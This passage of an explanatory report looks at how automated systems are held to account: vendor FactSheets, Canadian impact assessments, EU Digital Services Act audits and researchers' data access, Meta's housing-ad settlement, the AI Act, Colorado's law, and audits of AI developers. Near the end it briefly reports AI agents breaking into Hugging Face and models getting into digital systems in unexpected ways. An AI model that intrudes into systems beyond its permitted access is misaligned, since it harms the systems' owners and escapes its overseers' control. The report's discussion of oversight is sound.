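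Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. They were much less informative about their training data, where 22 got the lowest score. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", without describing the test.

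The interviews help explain why. Some vendors saw the FactSheet as an advertisement, since the coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry. Others feared that competitors would use public-records laws to read anything vendors told a government. Many vendors also build their products on another company's AI model and don't know what data it was trained on, so even an honest vendor may be unable to answer questions about that data.

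The coalition's review mostly checked whether the answers were complete, not whether they were true. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone. They found the documents more useful for starting a conversation with vendors. For example, if a vendor writes that it controls bias through human review, the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. One city's privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but candid answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it.

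The sample is small, and the FactSheets were voluntary. Vendors might disclose more if a law required it, but they might also become more guarded, because a candid answer could then lose them a contract or lead to a penalty. A government could reduce this risk by requiring a full account for the buyer and an independent reviewer, and a shorter one for the public.

### What would make the documents harder to ignore

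An assessment can inform outsiders and make officials consider questions they would otherwise miss. But the people who want to launch the system decide how to describe it. Outside review, penalties, and a ban on using systems without a published register entry would all limit that freedom, though none has been well tested for algorithms.

Outside review is supported by the strongest evidence, though most of it comes from other fields. In the Gujarat experiment, factory auditors reported far more accurately when the factories no longer chose or paid them and engineers repeated some of their measurements. Canada could apply this by having the Secretariat assign the peer reviewers and check a random sample of Level I assessments. Kuehnert and colleagues also favour using independent audits, pilots and testing alongside vendors' documents, but present this as a hypothesis.

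The evidence for penalties is also indirect. Penalties probably explain why Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up the most, but the fines in New York's hiring law seem to have done little while the city hardly looked for violations. A penalty for missing or false assessments is therefore unlikely to do much unless someone checks for them.

The case for banning the use of unlisted systems is mostly theoretical. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, but it is too early to judge the effect. Canada already has a similar rule, which requires a department to publish its assessment before it starts using a system. Yet Das and colleagues cite a count of 303 automated government tools, of which only 4%, about 12, had a public assessment.

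Many of the other 291 tools may be exempt, because the directive covers only decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests, and the Government of Canada requires assessments for systems developed or bought since April 2020. Canada could settle the question by adding a field to its register for either a link to the assessment or the department's reason for not needing one. The Secretariat could then stop any system whose department had left the field blank, and outsiders could challenge reasons that looked weak.

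## How can companies' systems be opened to outside scrutiny?

Canada's register and impact assessments cover only the government's systems. Companies rarely have to publish anything similar. In most countries a company has no general duty to explain its decisions, can treat its software as a trade secret, and can tell unhappy customers to go elsewhere. Outsiders can usually examine a company's systems only if a law gives them access or the company agrees.

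### When private design works like a public rule

*Agentic AI* (2026) cites research showing that Amazon, which both runs its marketplace and competes in it, recommends its own brands over comparable products from other sellers. A small bookshop can promote its own publications without anyone demanding an audit, but Amazon makes a similar choice on a far larger scale. Independent sellers who can't reach as many customers elsewhere have to accept Amazon's ranking much as shopkeepers accept a city's planning rules, except that they can't vote on the ranking or read how it works.

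Opponents of compulsory audits usually argue that competition and liability already discipline companies, because customers leave a bad service and people it harms can sue. They also say audits would add costs that large companies can absorb more easily than smaller rivals, and might expose trade secrets to competitors.

Customers can hold a company to account without outside scrutiny when they can see what they are getting. A shopper who notices late deliveries can try another shop. But someone who is never shown an advertisement for a flat doesn't know they missed it, so they neither leave the platform nor sue. The people affected are often not the customers, either. Employers buy hiring software, and a rejected applicant can't switch to a different product. The case for outside scrutiny is therefore strongest when a company is hard to avoid, when its mistakes are hard to notice, or when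 it sells its software to someone other than the people it affects.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess how its service, including its recommendation software, contributes to "systemic risks" such as illegal content, harm to children and interference with elections, and take steps to reduce them. Article 37 also requires each company to be audited at least once a year by an independent auditor, which the company chooses and pays. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, it must recommend improvements, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains.

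Nineteen services published their first audits at the end of 2024. Three large firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, and rarely questioned whether it had judged the risks correctly. For example, a platform must reassess its risks before it launches a feature that could seriously affect them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say that any particular feature should have had an assessment.

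In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a general assurance standard with methods borrowed from financial auditing, such as reading policies, interviewing managers and watching a procedure at one moment. These methods suit a payroll system, which will probably work the same way tomorrow, but they work less well for a recommendation system, which responds differently to each user and keeps changing.

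Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what a platform shows them. An auditor could set up accounts for invented 15-year-olds and check whether their interests affect the advertisements they get. The researchers also cite a study that used test accounts to examine the reasons TikTok gives for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok said they had "commented on similar videos", although they had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would not have known that these were false.

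KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits. On individual duties, 79% of the auditors' opinions were positive, up from 72% a year earlier, and negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. Yet 19 of the 23 services got a negative opinion overall, which is possible because a service has many duties and can fail overall on a few of them. If a service had 30 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have an 84% chance of failing at least one.

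The percentages also leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. On the central duty to assess systemic risks, auditors gave 32% of services a fully positive opinion and reached no conclusion on 18%. Comparisons between services are even less reliable. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions, but its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for each duty in the article. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in presenting them as a source of steady improvement.

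### How X replaced a critical auditor

The social network X was the only service to get negative opinions on managing systemic risks in the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but did not produce that assessment. It then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was unclear and that the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, was still investigating.

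For the second round, X hired a different firm, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold their opinion on any duty the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. BDO followed the advice. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty that year, but the overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations.

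X was entitled to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require companies to do so from time to time. X's motive can only be inferred. But the law let it replace a critical auditor with one likely to say less. The Gujarat experiment removed this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random. The industry group's advice also means auditors may say nothing about the duties a platform is most likely to have broken.

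In the second round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, no auditor gave any platform a negative opinion on researchers' access to data, partly because testing was limited and investigations were still open. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers.

### What researchers can see

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers two ways to get data from large platforms. In both cases, they must be studying systemic risks and be independent of commercial interests. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that since 2023 researchers have been able to ask a platform for automated access to data that anyone can see on its site, such as public posts, which they would otherwise have to collect one by one. Since October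 2025, researchers who meet stricter conditions have also been able to apply to national regulators for a platform's internal data.

X approved barely 5% of researchers' requests for public data, according to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site Netzpolitik. The European Commission ruled that a platform can't take more than two months to process a request, and can't ban eligible researchers from scraping public posts (collecting them with software). X was in a weak position to cite privacy as a reason to limit access, as platforms often do, because it sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

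In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problem. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that don't forbid eligible researchers from scraping. X has six months to carry out the plan, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). An independent audit will follow, and X must implement its recommendations in full. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its arrangements for the audit, and the Commission clarified several points in response.

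The six months run until January 2027, so X's promises remain largely untested. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes a tracker in which researchers share their correspondence with platforms. The tracker contained no case in which X had granted direct access. X's legal challenge to the decision is still before the EU's courts, and a ruling in X's favour could weaken researchers' rights on every platform.

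Even researchers who get access may receive a misleading sample. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe how they tested Instagram's and TikTok's official research tools. They created test accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded everything the platforms showed them, and then searched for the same posts through the research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49.35% of the posts because it excludes accounts with too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and some of these had already been viewed millions of times. Political posts became unavailable at about twice the rate.

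The tools also removed much of the information attached to each post. TikTok sends 186 pieces of information about a post to a user's browser but gives researchers only 32. The missing information includes labels showing that the platform had moderated a post or reduced its reach. Researchers can therefore study what users posted more easily than what the company's software did with it. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had collected their own data, which is a strong argument for protecting scraping. They also want X's audit to compare the data researchers receive with what users see. This comparison would reveal gaps that an auditor would miss by only checking that X had an application form.

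Companies' internal data could fill some of the gaps in outside scrutiny, but this route has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that nobody had yet obtained any data, seven months after the route opened. At least one team had already published an account of its rejection to help later applicants (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

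The Commission has had more success with problems it can check on a screen. On 30 November 2026 it bound Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to a set of promises it had made. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The promises cover reports and appeals and do not help researchers.

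Republicans in the US House of Representatives call the Act censorship. The objection has some force against the duty to manage risks to "civic discourse", because a public authority then judges how a company handles lawful speech. It is much weaker against data access. The researchers X turned away wanted to study public posts, and giving them access wouldn't require X to remove anything.

### A numerical target for Meta's housing advertisements

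American officials took a different approach to Meta, enforcing an old law against one company and negotiating a target that a reviewer could check. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing, including in advertisements. After the federal housing department investigated, the Justice Department sued Meta and settled the case in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and agreed not to let housing advertisers target people by race, sex or other protected characteristics.

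Removing those options could solve only part of the problem, because Meta's software also chose which eligible people saw each advertisement. A landlord could select everyone in a city, and the software could still show the advertisement mainly to White people if it predicted they were more likely to respond. Meta therefore agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System".

techyes' *Meta equitable ads system settlement* describes how it works. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system measures the overall mix of ages, sexes and estimated races among them. It compares this with the mix among everyone who was eligible to see the advertisement. If the two differ too much, it adjusts how the advertisement is delivered to bring them closer.

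The size of the difference is called the variance. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed the system, calculated it with a formula called the Earth Mover's Distance. Suppose women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive only 38% of the impressions (the times the advertisement appears on someone's screen). To match the eligible audience, 12% of the impressions would have to move from men to women, so the variance is 12%.

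The targets set the share of Meta's housing advertisements that had to have a variance of at most 10%, and the share that had to have a variance of at most 5%. The table shows Guidehouse's results for estimated race in one period that began in September.

| Variance | Apparent target | Advertisements that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| 5% or less | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta could meet the target even though almost a fifth of the advertisements it covered had a variance above 10%. The targets also applied only to advertisements with at least 300 impressions. The system compared the people who saw an advertisement with those eligible to see it, so it could not correct a bias in the advertiser's choice of area.

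The Justice Department had to consent to Guidehouse as reviewer, which made Guidehouse more independent than an auditor the company picks alone. It checked Meta's report for each four-month period and found that Meta had met the targets for January to April 2023 and May to August 2024. In the period shown in the table, its figures matched Meta's exactly. But Guidehouse calculated them from data Meta supplied, and it lacked the detailed records behind the totals, so it supplemented its analysis with an artificial dataset. The match shows that Meta did the sums correctly, but not that it counted the impressions correctly or estimated people's race accurately.

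The settlement still had several things that New York's hiring law lacks, including a pass mark, a government-approved reviewer, and a court that could enforce the terms. But it applied only to Meta, and court oversight was due to last only until 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. In January 2026, the department's public page of compliance reports still listed its last update as 24 January 2025. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced what happened to the system when the oversight ended, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta still uses it or how well it works.

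### Who checks high-risk AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many of the systems in earlier sections as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or determines who gets public benefits. The provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, test it, document it and make human oversight possible. Before selling it, the provider must also complete a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets these requirements.

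For most of these uses, under Article 43, the provider checks its own documents and procedures, then signs a declaration that the system complies. Outside assessment is mandatory mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A provider can also decide that its system falls outside the high-risk category because, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons, but similar discretion let New York employers exempt themselves from audits.

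The case for self-assessment is that the provider knows the system best, few outside bodies have the necessary expertise, and compulsory approval could delay small companies for months. National authorities can also inspect a system later and demand its documents, its training data and, in some circumstances, its source code. But if they seldom inspect, the provider's own declaration may be the only check. Much then depends on the owners' own answers, as Canada's self-assessments show.

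These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the duties would apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Nobody will therefore be able to judge for some time how honestly providers assess themselves.

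### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on discrimination by AI. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and credit. Deployers would also have had to write an annual impact assessment, but the law did not require an independent audit.

That law never took effect. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and let people correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

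The change spares companies much paperwork, some of which might have been as uninformative as Canada's weaker assessments. It also leaves most of the checking to the people affected. A rejected rental applicant can correct a wrong income figure but can't see whether the software rejects people like them more often, and no one else is required to look for that pattern.

### Developers of general AI models

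The companies that develop models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decide which requests a model refuses, how it answers a question about chest pain, and how readily it agrees with the user. More than a billion people use AI, so one change in training can affect the advice that many of them receive. Other companies build hiring tools and government software on these models.

Chatbots are in one respect easier to examine than a welfare agency's software, since anyone can ask them thousands of questions and compare the answers. But testers need the developer's records to find out what other people ask, what the developer rewarded during training, and why an answer changed from one month to the next.

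European researchers may soon have a legal right to some of those records. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the first chatbot placed there. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that its search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, has four months to comply with the rules on risk assessments, yearly audits and researchers' access, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if it doesn't. But the rules apply to ChatGPT as a search engine, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that search is only part of how people use it. The rules may not cover someone who discusses a diagnosis with ChatGPT without searching the web.

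The AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, including technical documentation, that are separate from those in the Digital Services Act. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of rules don't fit together neatly. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require the developer to provide access. These experts would work for the regulator, whereas auditors under the Digital Services Act are hired by the platforms they audit.

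The United States has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord that endorsed outside auditors. The accord says companies "should" adopt four layers of controls, but it has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date.

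Other governments have also sought promises from companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. Google and Meta did not sign.

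Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, so developers would no longer control who examines their models or when. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could block a dangerous model, but developers would have no binding federal safety standards to meet beforehand.

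The table separates these plans from what had happened by 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Can a government enforce it? | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act rules for ChatGPT's search | Yes, with fines | The Commission had designated ChatGPT, and OpenAI had until about January 2027 to comply |
| White House accord | No | Six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December |
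| Paris Call | No | Governments and companies had signed it, without deadlines |
| The three proposals in Congress | Yes, if they become law, by blocking dangerous models | None had become law |

Earlier promises had mixed results. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to have outsiders test the security of their models. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* found some evidence that the pledges had encouraged companies to report their progress. But when FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their promises, only some said yes. Companies may also have done some of this work without any pledge, so the pledges' effect is hard to measure.

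The new deadline is more specific, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor. They will learn much less if the company also decides what the auditor may examine and publish, as OpenAI largely did when outside researchers investigated its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

The audits will also be narrow. The controls that the White House described on 3 December are meant to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. The incidents of 2026 showed that this danger is serious, but an auditor could check for it thoroughly without examining how a model advises patients or ranks job applicants. A government that wanted audits to cover those choices would have to add them to the audit standard and give auditors the right to see the developer's training and test records.
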